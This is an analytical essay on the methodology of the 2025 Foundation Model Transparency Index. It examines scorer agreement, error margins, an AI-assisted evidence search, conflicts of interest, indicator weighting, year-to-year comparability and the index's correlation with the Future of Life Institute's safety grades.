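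κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 if the scorers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict.

Calculating it requires the share of points that each scorer awarded, which Wan and colleagues don't give. In the final scores, companies earned about 41% of the available points, but before they replied the share could have been as low as 31%. If the two scorers were equally generous, the results are as follows:

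| Share of points each scorer awarded | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 57.2% | 0.75 |
| 36% | 53.9% | 0.77 |
| 41% | 51.6% | 0.78 |

This is good agreement for a task that needs so much judgment. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for each of the earlier editions.

The middle row also suggests that awarded points are less reliable than zeros. At 36%, each scorer would have awarded 468 points, with 399 awarded by both. The second scorer would therefore have refused about 15% of the first scorer's points but overturned only about 8% of the first scorer's zeros.

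However, a single agreement rate for all 13 companies can hide differences between them. xAI earned only 14 points, and two people who each awarded points at random on 14% of the questions would agree 76% of the time. If the scorers agreed on 89.4% of xAI's marks, kappa for xAI would be only 0.56. Evaluators should publish the agreement rate for each company and each topic.

### Turning disagreements into a margin of error

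EleutherAI objected in 2023 to scorers settling their disagreements by discussion, because disagreement is useful information. It suggested showing the disagreement with error bars or giving the company a lower score on the disputed item.

Lowering scores on unclear questions would be a mistake, because it would penalize companies for the lack of clarity and give more influence to the questions that are easiest to mark. The OECD and Joint Research Centre's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) similarly warns that giving more weight to well-measured data favors readily available information over information that is harder to measure.

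Error bars are a better idea, and a rough version takes only a few lines. The scorers disagreed on an average of 10.6 marks per company. If each disputed mark could have gone either way, like a coin toss, the standard deviation of a company's total would be

√(10.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6 points.

That gives a 95% margin of about 3.2 points either side of one company's score, and about 4.5 points for the difference between two companies. Six of the 12 gaps between neighbors in the 2025 ranking are smaller than 4.5 points. Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta finished in that order, each within four points of the next, so their exact order means little. (Google's ten-point lead over Meta is large enough to mean something.)

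The true margin is probably wider, because this calculation covers only the marks on which the scorers disagreed, and two people can easily make the same mistake.

### Why another team might score differently

Besides written notes, scorers on the same team share discussions of difficult cases and habits that nobody writes down. In 2023, for example, the FMTI's scorers had an informal habit of giving a company credit for admitting that it didn't do something, where an outsider could reasonably have given a zero.

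The 2025 notes are more detailed but still leave room for interpretation. IBM received three points for having no access to watsonx.ai's usage data. A second team might well have refused those points, but two scorers who shared the first team's reading of the rule would have agreed to award them.

The closest thing to a test by outsiders is EleutherAI's rescoring of BLOOM-Z, which raised its score from 53 to 85. The writers had ties to the project and rejected some of the questions, but by their count at least seven points depended on whether a software license counts as a statement of what users may do. This disagreement over how to read a document accounts for more than twice the 3.2-point margin above.

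A proper test of how much scores depend on the scorers would not be very expensive. A second team could score a random sample of 300 items from the published company reports, with the original marks and justifications hidden and no contact with the first team. If the two teams agreed on 85% of the items, that agreement rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Some evaluators invite a panel of outside experts to grade the companies, but this is not a substitute unless a second panel repeats the grading.

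### What human searchers missed

Scorers can only mark the evidence they have. To test how complete that evidence was for the six companies that didn't write their own reports, Wan and colleagues ran a second search with an AI agent.

The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, received each indicator's definition, scoring notes and sample answer. It could make up to ten web searches per indicator, but only on the company's own sites, and could extract text from PDF files, where companies often put technical details. Team members then compared its findings with their own for each indicator and recorded whether they or the agent had found more.

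| Indicators | Human team found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All 100 | 8 | 13 |

These are averages per company. The agent did better than the team for five of the six companies and tied with it on Alibaba, at 16 indicators each. Wan and colleagues think the difference between the groups comes from where companies put the information. Facts about data and computing tend to be deep inside a few long documents, which people read well, while facts about products and policies are scattered across many web pages.

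When a team searches by hand, it may give a zero on a downstream indicator only because nobody opened the right page. The 2025 scores are less prone to this error because the team added the agent's useful findings to its own before scoring. In 2023, the team relied on its own search for all ten companies, so some of that year's zeros are probably wrong.

Extra information might not meet the indicator's requirements, or might support a point the company would have earned anyway, so the figure of 13 doesn't mean that scorers wrongly gave 13 zeros per company.

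Two searches can also both miss something. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If *h* facts turn up only in the human search, *a* only in the agent's and *b* in both, and if the two searches are independent, the number that both missed is roughly

*h* × *a* / *b*.

Wan and colleagues don't report *b*, the number of facts that both searches found. If we treat their 8 and 13 as facts that only one side found, the estimate is that both searches missed about 2.6 facts per company if *b* is 40, and about 5.2 if *b* is 20. The real number could be higher, because both searches are likely to miss an obscure page.

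The agent also often returned material that looked relevant but did not answer the question. Its write-ups were much longer than the FMTI team's, which left more room for such errors, and the team sometimes needed expert knowledge to spot them. An evaluator who let an agent award the points would therefore have fewer wrong zeros but more undeserved points. The FMTI team asked the agent to score each indicator but used only its evidence and reasoning, and people decided every published score.

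Claude 4 was released in May 2025, and newer agents would probably miss fewer facts. An evaluator who uses one should repeat the comparison, because the balance between missed facts and false leads may have changed.

### The evaluators' own interests

Anthropic made the model behind the agent and was also one of the six companies the agent investigated. The results give no sign of favoritism, since the agent missed information on nine indicators for Anthropic and found extra information on 13, both very close to the averages. Readers can consider this possible bias only because Wan and colleagues named the model.

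They are similarly open about themselves. Four of the paper's eight authors declare a past or present connection to a company that they scored:

- Kevin Klyman started a job at Google in October 2025. The paper states that the team had finalized all the scores by then, that he took no further part, and that Rishi Bommasani reviewed his contributions.
- Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2011–12. He also consulted for Microsoft until 2023 and co-founded Together AI, neither of which received a score in 2025.
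- Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020.
- Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024.

The two Stanford institutes behind the index have relationships with many of the companies, including partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues state that these relationships did not affect the research. Bommasani has no ties to the companies but helped write the EU's Code of Practice, which matters when the paper compares companies that signed the Code with those that didn't.

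Google's score of 41 is almost exactly average, so there is no obvious sign that it benefited. IBM's 95 is more suspicious, but readers can check it because the team published IBM's answers and a justification for each mark. IBM earned six points on usage and impact by explaining that it lacked the information or could not share it. If a stricter scorer took those points away, IBM would still have 89, 17 more than Writer.

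Using two scorers does little to protect against bias from an interest they share, such as their employer's partnership with a company. Evaluators could ask outsiders to score the companies their institution works with, and require team members to stop scoring a company as soon as they start discussing a job there. Disclosing interests is still valuable, but readers then have to guess how much those interests affected the scores.

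### Equal points still carry weights

Even if every mark is correct, the evaluator has to combine 100 of them into a score. The FMTI gives one point for each, but as the OECD explains, "equal weighting does not mean 'no weights'". The evaluator is still deciding what matters most, because a topic with more questions counts for more.

If topic *k* has *n*ₖ indicators and a company earns a share *a*ₖ of its points, the company's total is

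*S* = *n*₁*a*₁ + *n*₂*a*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*a*ₖ.

In 2025, data acquisition had 12 indicators, computing nine, risks five and accountability three. Full disclosure about data acquisition could therefore raise a company's score four times as much as full disclosure about accountability, which covers oversight, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments. That weighting may be justified, but the number of indicators on a topic can also reflect how easily the topic divides into parts.

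For this reason, EleutherAI complained that releasing weights and data earned only three points out of 100 in 2023, one for the weights and two for the data. EleutherAI also objected that some pairs of questions were one question with several possible answers. For example, one indicator covered whether a company had evaluated its model for unintentional harms, and another covered whether outsiders could reproduce the evaluation, so a company that did no evaluation lost both points.

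The OECD recognizes this as a form of double counting but advises against merging two indicators just because they are correlated. In its example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website were strongly correlated (0.88) but arguably describe different things. The same reasoning justifies keeping some of the FMTI's pairs separate. In 2025, twelve companies published evaluations of their models' abilities but only two made them reproducible, so asking about reproducibility clearly adds information.

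Adding points also lets a company make up for silence on one subject with disclosure on another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the root:

*G* = (*a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₖ)^(1/*k*).

This penalizes low marks more heavily, and a zero on any topic makes the whole score zero. That is far too harsh for the FMTI. Wan and colleagues publish results for 15 of the larger topics. Only IBM and Writer scored above zero on all 15, so the other 11 companies would score zero overall.

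A minimum standard on the topics that matter most would be more practical. A customer who cares about safety might consider only companies that earned at least three of the five points for disclosure about risks. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI would qualify, but Writer, which ranked second overall, would not.

### Recalculating the 2025 ranking

Changing the weights is the best way to find out whether they matter. Wan and colleagues report each company's average across 15 topics, which gives every topic the same weight regardless of how many questions it has. Ranking the companies by that average leaves the top four unchanged, but Amazon passes Google, and Meta passes DeepSeek.

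The changes come partly from leaving out indicators, because the 15 topics contain only 89 of the 100. They omit four small topics: how companies process data, their training methods, other resources (the organizational chart and the model's cost) and accountability. On the 89 indicators, with the weights unchanged, Meta leads DeepSeek by 31 points to 27, because DeepSeek earned five of the 11 omitted points and Meta earned none. Amazon and Google are level on 35.

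The published results are detailed enough to restore the four omitted topics. In one of them, other resources, only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned anything. The other three topics have three indicators each, so each point adds a third of a topic. With all 19 topics weighted equally, Google is again ahead of Amazon and DeepSeek is ahead of Meta. The order matches the published ranking, except that xAI finishes slightly above Midjourney instead of tying with it.

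A tougher test is to take EleutherAI's objection seriously and make open weights worth ten points instead of one, for a maximum of 109. (Ten is an arbitrary choice, and the critics might want more.) Here are the results of all four calculations:

| Company | Published score | Average of 15 topics | Average of 19 topics | Ten points for open weights | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 93 | 95 | 104 | 1 |
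| Writer | 72 | 69 | 71 | 72 | 2–3 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 64 | 66 | 75 | 2–3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 52 | 47 | 46 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 40 | 42 | 41 | 5–6 |
| Amazon | 39 | 42 | 40 | 39 | 5–8 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 36 | 35 | 7–9 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 33 | 35 | 41 | 5–9 |
| Meta | 31 | 37 | 29 | 40 | 7–9 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 29 | 28 | 35 | 9–10 |
| Mistral | 18 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 11 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 12–13 |
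| xAI | 14 | 17 | 14 | 14 | 12–13 |

DeepSeek can rank anywhere from fifth to ninth, depending on what the evaluator values and which topics the average includes, so its exact rank mostly reflects those choices. The top three companies are the same in every case.

Some comparisons between developers barely depend on how the indicators are weighted. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty and its policy on keeping and deleting user data. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two indicators together counted for more than the other 13. If the others stayed at one point each, the two would have to average more than 6.5 points.

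### Testing the ranking properly

Comparing four sets of weights can show that a ranking is fragile, but not how likely each position is. The OECD recommends uncertainty analysis, which estimates how far the scores and ranks could move when the evaluator's choices change, and sensitivity analysis, which identifies the choice that moves them most. Evaluators can then publish each rank with its plausible range.

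For the FMTI, a test of this kind could work as follows:

1. Choose a range of reasonable weights for each topic, such as from half to double its present weight.
2. Pick a random weight for each topic from within its range.
3. Decide each mark on which the scorers originally disagreed by tossing a coin.
4. Leave out a few indicators at random, since another team would have written a slightly different list.
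5. Recalculate all the scores and ranks, and repeat the process 10,000 times.
6. Publish each company's median rank and the range that contains 90% of its results.
7. Run the test again with one source of uncertainty switched off at a time. If the ranges shrink most when the weights stay fixed, the weights are the main problem.

Outsiders could do most of this from the published marks. They would also need a list of the 138 disagreements for the third step, so the team should publish one.

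The test can't find the right weights, because there are none. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" and accepts that a composite score can still be valid if its makers are open about how they chose the weights. An evaluator can set weights by giving each expert a fixed number of points to divide among the items. The OECD finds that experts struggle to do this with more than 10 or 12 items, so the evaluator would have to ask about broad topics rather than 100 separate indicators. Readers who disagree with the experts could apply their own weights if the evaluator published a simple calculator with the results.

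### Ratings without a total

Some evaluators don't give a single total score. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what 13 organizations publish about the effects of their models after release. To write it, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They divided four broad practices into 19 smaller processes (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

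Nine of the 13 organizations also have 2025 FMTI scores. The others are the Allen Institute for AI, Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI. The report's web page doesn't give each organization a grade. It rates the progress of a group of "practice leaders" and then the progress of everyone else:

| Practice | Practice leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about usage | Significant | Limited or Moderate |
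| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two ratings for the rest of the field because one table on the page has "Limited" and the other has "Moderate". On a scale this coarse, the difference is substantial because it determines whether the other organizations are one or two steps behind the leaders on usage.

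Grouped ratings have two advantages over a total score. A rating of "Moderate" doesn't imply accuracy to one point in 100, and a strong result on one practice can't hide a weak result on another. Pratt and Tanjaya find that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. A total score would be much less useful because it would average those two findings together.

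But the ratings still depend on arithmetic. Somebody had to combine 19 processes into four ratings and decide where "Limited" ends and "Moderate" begins, which involves weights just as a total does. Rating companies in groups also makes the results useless for choosing between two suppliers, and it protects individual companies from embarrassment. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the founders of Partnership on AI, which assesses all five here. Because the ratings describe progress, a group that improved a lot from a very low level could get a better rating than one that was already open and stayed the same.

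An evaluator could combine the two approaches by publishing a separate result for each company on each topic, with a margin of error, and leaving the total score out of the headline. The FMTI already publishes most of what this requires. A hospital or a labor campaigner would learn far more from its chart of 15 topics than from the ranking, especially if the chart included the other four topics.

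## Can scores from different years be compared?

The best-known finding from the FMTI is that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI mentioned that the criteria had changed and that four companies were new to the index, but still announced the result under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline".

Coverage of the index soon dropped those qualifications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, lists "AI companies grew less transparent this year" as a highlight of its chapter on responsible AI. The highlight's only figures are the three averages, and it does not mention that the FMTI team had rewritten most of its questions. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* treats the same figures as a decline in overall disclosure. A summary from United Nations University describes transparency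 as "backsliding" after "improving for two straight years", although the index had recorded only one rise, from 2023 to 2024.

In the body of their paper, Wan and colleagues are more careful. They acknowledge that the average could have fallen for several reasons:

- Companies disclosed less.
- The team scored different companies.
- The team asked different questions.
- Fewer companies wrote their own reports.

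They add that most companies had a new flagship model. Only the first reason would mean that companies had become less transparent.

### The same nine companies

The simplest check is to compare only the companies that the team scored in both years, known as a matched panel. There are nine:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
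| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

(The 75 for AI21 Labs is its 2023 score of 25 plus the 50-point gain in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Wan and colleagues put Meta's fall at 23 points in one passage, but that is its fall since 2023.)

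The panel's average fell by about 6 points, roughly a third of the headline figure. The whole fall splits into three parts:

57.9 − 40.7 = (57.9 − 55.3) + (55.3 − 49.2) + (49.2 − 40.7) = 2.6 + 6.1 + 8.5.

About 11 points of the 17-point drop in the average score reflect a change in which developers were on the list. Developers that left account for 2.6 points. Five of the 14 in the 2024 edition did not return, and they had averaged 62.6. They included the developers of StarCoder, who had the top score. The other 8.5 points come from the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.

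The newcomers' low scores help show how transparent the industry was in 2025, but they are not evidence that any company disclosed less than before. The team had asked xAI for a report in 2024 too, and xAI did not provide one. That year the team scored only the companies that wrote reports, so the average of 58 covers only companies that volunteered. Under the same rule, the 2025 average would have covered seven companies and been 54.1, less than 4 points lower.

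The panel's average fall of 6 points also depends heavily on which companies are included. It would be 2.3 points without Mistral and 10.8 without IBM. Seven of the nine companies lost points, but three of those seven lost 6 or fewer.

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and team-prepared reports tend to score lower. The seven companies that wrote reports in both years averaged 56.0 in 2024 and 54.1 in 2025, a fall of 1.9 points. The missing reports may not fully explain the rest of the overall fall, because Mistral's flagship also changed from Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, to Medium 3, whose weights are closed. Mistral's upstream score dropped by 15 points, to zero. Some of that drop probably reflects a real change in how Mistral treats its most important model, and some may reflect the lack of a report.

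The matched panel also helps with longer comparisons. The six companies in all three editions averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. They lost more than half of their 2024 gains but stayed 7 points above their 2023 average, whereas Wan and colleagues write that the 2025 scores fell back to 2023 levels.

### Different questions

Comparing the same companies across years removes the effect of changing the companies, but not the effect of changing the indicators. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were reworded, split or merged from old ones, and only 9 were unchanged.

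Merging indicators can lower a company's score even if it publishes the same information as before. The old list had separate indicators for a model's input types, output types, components, size and architecture. The 2025 list combines these into one indicator, "basic model properties", which requires all five. A company that disclosed everything except the model's size would have earned four points under the old list and none under the new one.

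This probably explains much of the apparent drop in disclosure about models themselves. Companies earned 89% of the points for "model basics" in 2024 but 38% for "model information" in 2025. The newer category also includes harder questions, such as how much computing the model needs to produce an answer.

Other changes made points easier to get, such as the limit to the five largest data sources and the credit for lacking information. IBM benefited from that credit, so its 31-point gain probably overstates how much more the public learned.

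The trend is the opposite for "impact", which covers the effects of models after release. Companies earned 15% of the points in 2024 and 29% in 2025. This doesn't show that they became twice as open about those effects, because only one of the seven current impact indicators comes from the old list.

Nobody has published the net effect of all these changes on the average score. The new list was stricter in many places, so the 6-point fall may exaggerate the loss of disclosure, but the easier questions could have raised scores and hidden part of that loss.

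### What companies stopped publishing

The disclosures themselves give better evidence of declining transparency. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its flagship, Jurassic-2, took 6 × 10²³ calculations, used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and emitted 200–300 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. (Wan and colleagues print the emissions range as "2 – 300", evidently a misprint.) In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new flagship, Jamba, and instead referred readers to its computing providers' sustainability programs. It also stopped disclosing the amount of training data, which it had previously put at 1.2 trillion tokens.

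The choice of indicators can't explain this. In 2024, readers could find the energy use of AI21 Labs' flagship model, but in 2025 they could not.

Wan and colleagues give other examples:

- **OpenAI** named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025.
- **Meta** published a technical report on Llama 2, including the kinds of harmful request the model should refuse. It released no such report for Llama 4.
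- **Amazon** told customers in 2024 that it would notify them of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said that it doesn't publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models.

Some cases are harder to classify. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total computing time, 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial regression, but the total time is more useful than the number of chips for estimating how much computing the model required.

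These examples show that some companies became less transparent about particular subjects. They can't show how common this was, because Wan and colleagues selected them to illustrate regression. Some companies also became more transparent. Wan and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models' weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time. The two groups of companies are different, so these figures aren't directly comparable either.

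A fair test would count every gain and loss on the same subjects for all nine companies in the panel. The nine unchanged indicators would allow a partial test, but Wan and colleagues give only examples for them, not totals.

### Why not keep the old questions?

The simplest way to make scores comparable is to keep the questions the same, as the FMTI team did in 2024, so the rise from 37 to 58 is much easier to interpret than the later fall. The eight developers in both of those editions gained 19 points on average, close to the headline rise of 21, so a change in which companies were scored can't explain the rise.

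The team scored the same model twice for three of the developers. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained 6 for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4. Because the model and questions stayed the same, those gains must come from new disclosures, the switch to company reports, or differences in scoring.

But a fixed list of indicators gets worse over time. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives three reasons to revise the list: companies had misunderstood some indicators, most companies already satisfied many of them, and AI itself was changing. Companies earned 93% of the points for user interface disclosures, such as telling users they were dealing with an AI system. With scores that high, further improvement can barely raise the average.

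New practices are a more serious problem. The old list had no indicator for the sources of synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) or for the reasoning text a model generates before answering. If companies rely more on synthetic data and disclose nothing about it, an index that keeps the old list would show no decline in transparency. Companies also earned points on some old indicators for nearly empty answers, so keeping those indicators would make the trend consistent but not informative.

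Other indices have faced the same choice. The United Nations changed its Human Development Index several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, and the index remains one of the most popular measures of its kind. Its reports include a table of earlier years' scores recalculated on a consistent basis, so readers don't have to compare figures from different editions.

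### How to link two editions

Evaluators can revise an index and still measure change if they plan for it. One method comes from educational testing, where different groups of students often take different versions of an exam. The designers put the same questions, called anchors, in each version and compare the groups on those.

A common rule of thumb is that anchors should make up at least a fifth of a test, or 20 of the FMTI's 100 indicators. Nine is too few, since a change on one indicator would move a company's anchor score by 11 percentage points. The anchors should also cover the same range of topics as the whole index. If most were about computing, anchor scores could fall while companies were becoming more open about everything else.

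Companies know which disclosures earn points, and if they also knew which indicators were permanent anchors, they could concentrate on those. Exams mostly avoid this problem by keeping their questions secret. An evaluator could reduce it by replacing a few anchors in each edition, as long as consecutive editions shared at least 20.

A more complete method is to score one year's evidence under both versions. Let *P* be the panel's average in 2024 under the old questions, *N* its average in 2025 under the new ones, and *O* the average it would have had in 2025 under the old ones. Then

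*N* − *P* = (*N* − *O*) + (*O* − *P*).

The first part is the effect of changing the questions, and the second is the change measured with the old questions. *P* is about 55 and *N* is about 49, but nobody has published *O*. Three invented values show how much depends on it:

| *O*, the 2025 average under the old questions | Effect of the new questions | Change under the old questions |
|---|---|---|
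| 45 | +4 | −10 |
| 52 | −3 | −3 |
| 58 | −9 | +3 |

All three are consistent with the published 6-point fall, including the one in which companies disclosed more.

The team could still estimate *O* from the published reports. Scoring nine companies on the 91 changed indicators would take 819 marks, compared with 1,300 for the whole 2025 edition, and scoring a random sample would take less work. However, companies wrote their 2025 reports to answer the new questions, so those reports would omit some information that the old questions covered. The estimate of *O* would therefore be too low, which would make the decline look too large.

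Scoring the 2024 reports under the new questions would have the opposite bias. Those reports would lack information that nobody had asked for yet, which would make 2024 look worse and the decline look smaller. The team should score the reports both ways and publish both results. If both showed that disclosure had fallen, the claim would be much stronger. For future revisions, the team could avoid most of the bias by asking a few willing companies to answer both the old and new questions in the same year.

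The calculation should use a matched panel, with a separate result for companies that wrote their own reports in both years. Otherwise, a change in who took part could still look like a change in disclosure. Until someone does this, a chart of the FMTI's averages should have a break in the line between 2024 and 2025.

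## Do other evaluations rank the same developers alike?

In July 2026, seven months after the latest FMTI came out, the Future of Life Institute published grades for nine AI companies, including one for how well each shares information. Eight of the nine also have FMTI scores. Among those eight, both evaluations put Anthropic first, with Google and OpenAI next, but DeepSeek came fourth on the FMTI and tied for last in the institute's grades.

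### Why agreement counts as evidence

Convergent validity is agreement between a score and other measures of the same thing. If two surveyors independently measure a hill with different instruments and both get 312 meters, the hill is probably about that high, because separate mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong answer.

When evaluations rank the same developers alike, their agreement supports the rankings only to the extent that the evaluators worked independently. Evaluators of AI companies read many of the same documents, borrow each other's methods and sometimes share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

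Disagreement is harder to interpret. When two evaluations rank an AI company differently, one of them may be wrong, or they may be measuring different qualities. A tape measure and a set of scales would put ten people in different orders even if both were accurate.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a good measure should agree with other measures of the same quality and agree less with measures of different qualities. Psychologists call the second property discriminant validity. A transparency score should therefore match other transparency scores more closely than it matches, for example, safety grades.

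### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in 2026. The index covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. They used company documents, safety test results and news reports, which the FMTI team excludes. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. (Z.ai is the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI.)

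Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Letting experts choose the weights has an advantage over adding up points, because an expert can recognize that one serious failure matters more than five minor successes. But the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often the reviewers agreed or tell whether a C came from reviewers who all gave a C or from a mixture of As and Fs.

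The choice of reviewers matters too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalizes open models, whose business users can add the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable objection to some of the safety grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral could not publish more about its own practices.

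### What counts as sharing information

The Information Sharing domain is the closest match to the FMTI, but its ten indicators cover more than transparency:

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Technical specifications | Publishing system prompts; publishing a detailed account of how the model should behave |
| Voluntary cooperation | Reporting to a G7 scheme for AI developers; signing the EU's Code of Practice; signing the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul; answering the institute's survey; endorsing a statement on superintelligence |
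| Risks and incidents | Reporting serious incidents; speaking publicly about extreme risks |
| Public policy | Positions and lobbying on AI safety laws |

The first group concerns public information. So does the G7 scheme, because the OECD publishes the companies' reports in full. But signing a code or supporting a law is a decision about conduct, and a company can do either while disclosing very little.

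The survey indicator measures both public disclosure and cooperation with the people who organize the grading. A company that responds tells the public something, because the institute publishes the answers, but those answers can also improve the company's grades elsewhere in the index.

Endorsing the superintelligence statement has even less to do with transparency. The institute's open letter of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. A company that published a detailed explanation of why it opposed the ban would be transparent about its position but would not satisfy this indicator.

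These two indicators probably did not affect the grades much. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive signed the statement, yet it got a D. Alibaba and xAI did neither and also got a D. But with no published weights, readers can only guess how each reviewer treated the two indicators.

Mistral's grade, a D-, is more puzzling because it is lower than Alibaba's, even though Mistral signed both the EU's Code and the Seoul commitments and Alibaba signed neither. The institute found no published system prompts or behavior specifications from either company. The reviewers may have marked Mistral down because its chief executive openly dismisses warnings about extreme risks as "distraction tactics", while Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss the subject. If so, they were grading Mistral's opinions rather than its transparency, since the public knows more about Mistral's view than about Alibaba's.

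### Comparing the two rankings

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The first step is to rank the eight companies on both measures, giving tied companies the average of the places they share:

| Company | FMTI 2025 | Rank | Information Sharing 2026 | Rank | Difference | Difference squared |
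|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | B+ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | B- | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | B- | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | D- | 7.5 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | D+ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | D | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | D- | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | D | 5.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The squared differences add up to 20.5. The other figures needed are the spread of each set of ranks, which is the sum of their squared distances from the average rank of 4.5. That comes to 42 for the FMTI and, because of the ties, 40.5 for the institute's grades. Spearman's rank correlation is then

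ρ = (42 + 40.5 − 20.5) / (2 × √(42 × 40.5)) ≈ 0.75.

The two evaluations agree fairly strongly. If one of the lists were in random order, a match at least this close would occur only about 2% of the time. Of the 28 pairs of companies, the evaluations put 21 in the same order and four in opposite orders, and the institute's grades tie the other three.

DeepSeek and xAI account for 90% of the squared differences. Without DeepSeek, the correlation rises to 0.93.

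But most of the agreement comes from both evaluations placing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other five companies. Among those five, the correlation is about −0.05, so the FMTI's order doesn't predict the institute's. The comparison therefore gives some support to the claim that Anthropic discloses more than Mistral, but none to the FMTI's order for DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI.

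### How much a correlation of 0.75 can show

With only eight companies, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.95, so the true agreement could be anything from slight to almost perfect. The institute concentrates on companies with the most capable models, so the eight don't include IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the FMTI's top three, and the comparison can't show whether those three deserve their large lead.

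The ties lose information as well. Google and OpenAI both got a B-, but their averages before rounding might have been noticeably different.

Some disagreements could reflect changes at the companies, because the two evaluations were done most of a year apart. The FMTI team prepared its reports in May and June 2025 and heard from companies in August and September, while the institute's evidence runs to June 2026. By then every company had a newer flagship model. For example, the institute assessed GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and Muse Spark for Meta, where the FMTI team had assessed o3 and Llama 4.

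That explanation is less convincing for xAI. It ranked fourth overall in the institute's previous edition, which came out in the same month as the 2025 FMTI, and then fell to seventh. The institute therefore had a higher opinion of xAI at the time when the FMTI ranked it joint last. (This comparison uses overall safety grades, which cover much more than information sharing.)

Unreliable grading also limits how far two measures can agree. If their reliabilities are *r*₁ and *r*₂, where 1 means no random error, the highest correlation to expect between them is

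√(*r*₁ × *r*₂).

Suppose the FMTI had a reliability of 0.9 and the institute's grades had a reliability of 0.7. Even if both measured exactly the same quality, their correlation would typically be no higher than √(0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.79, so a correlation of 0.75 would be close to the maximum. If the institute's grades were much more reliable, a correlation of 0.75 could reflect a real difference in what the two evaluations measure. The institute could help settle this by publishing its reviewers' individual grades without their names.

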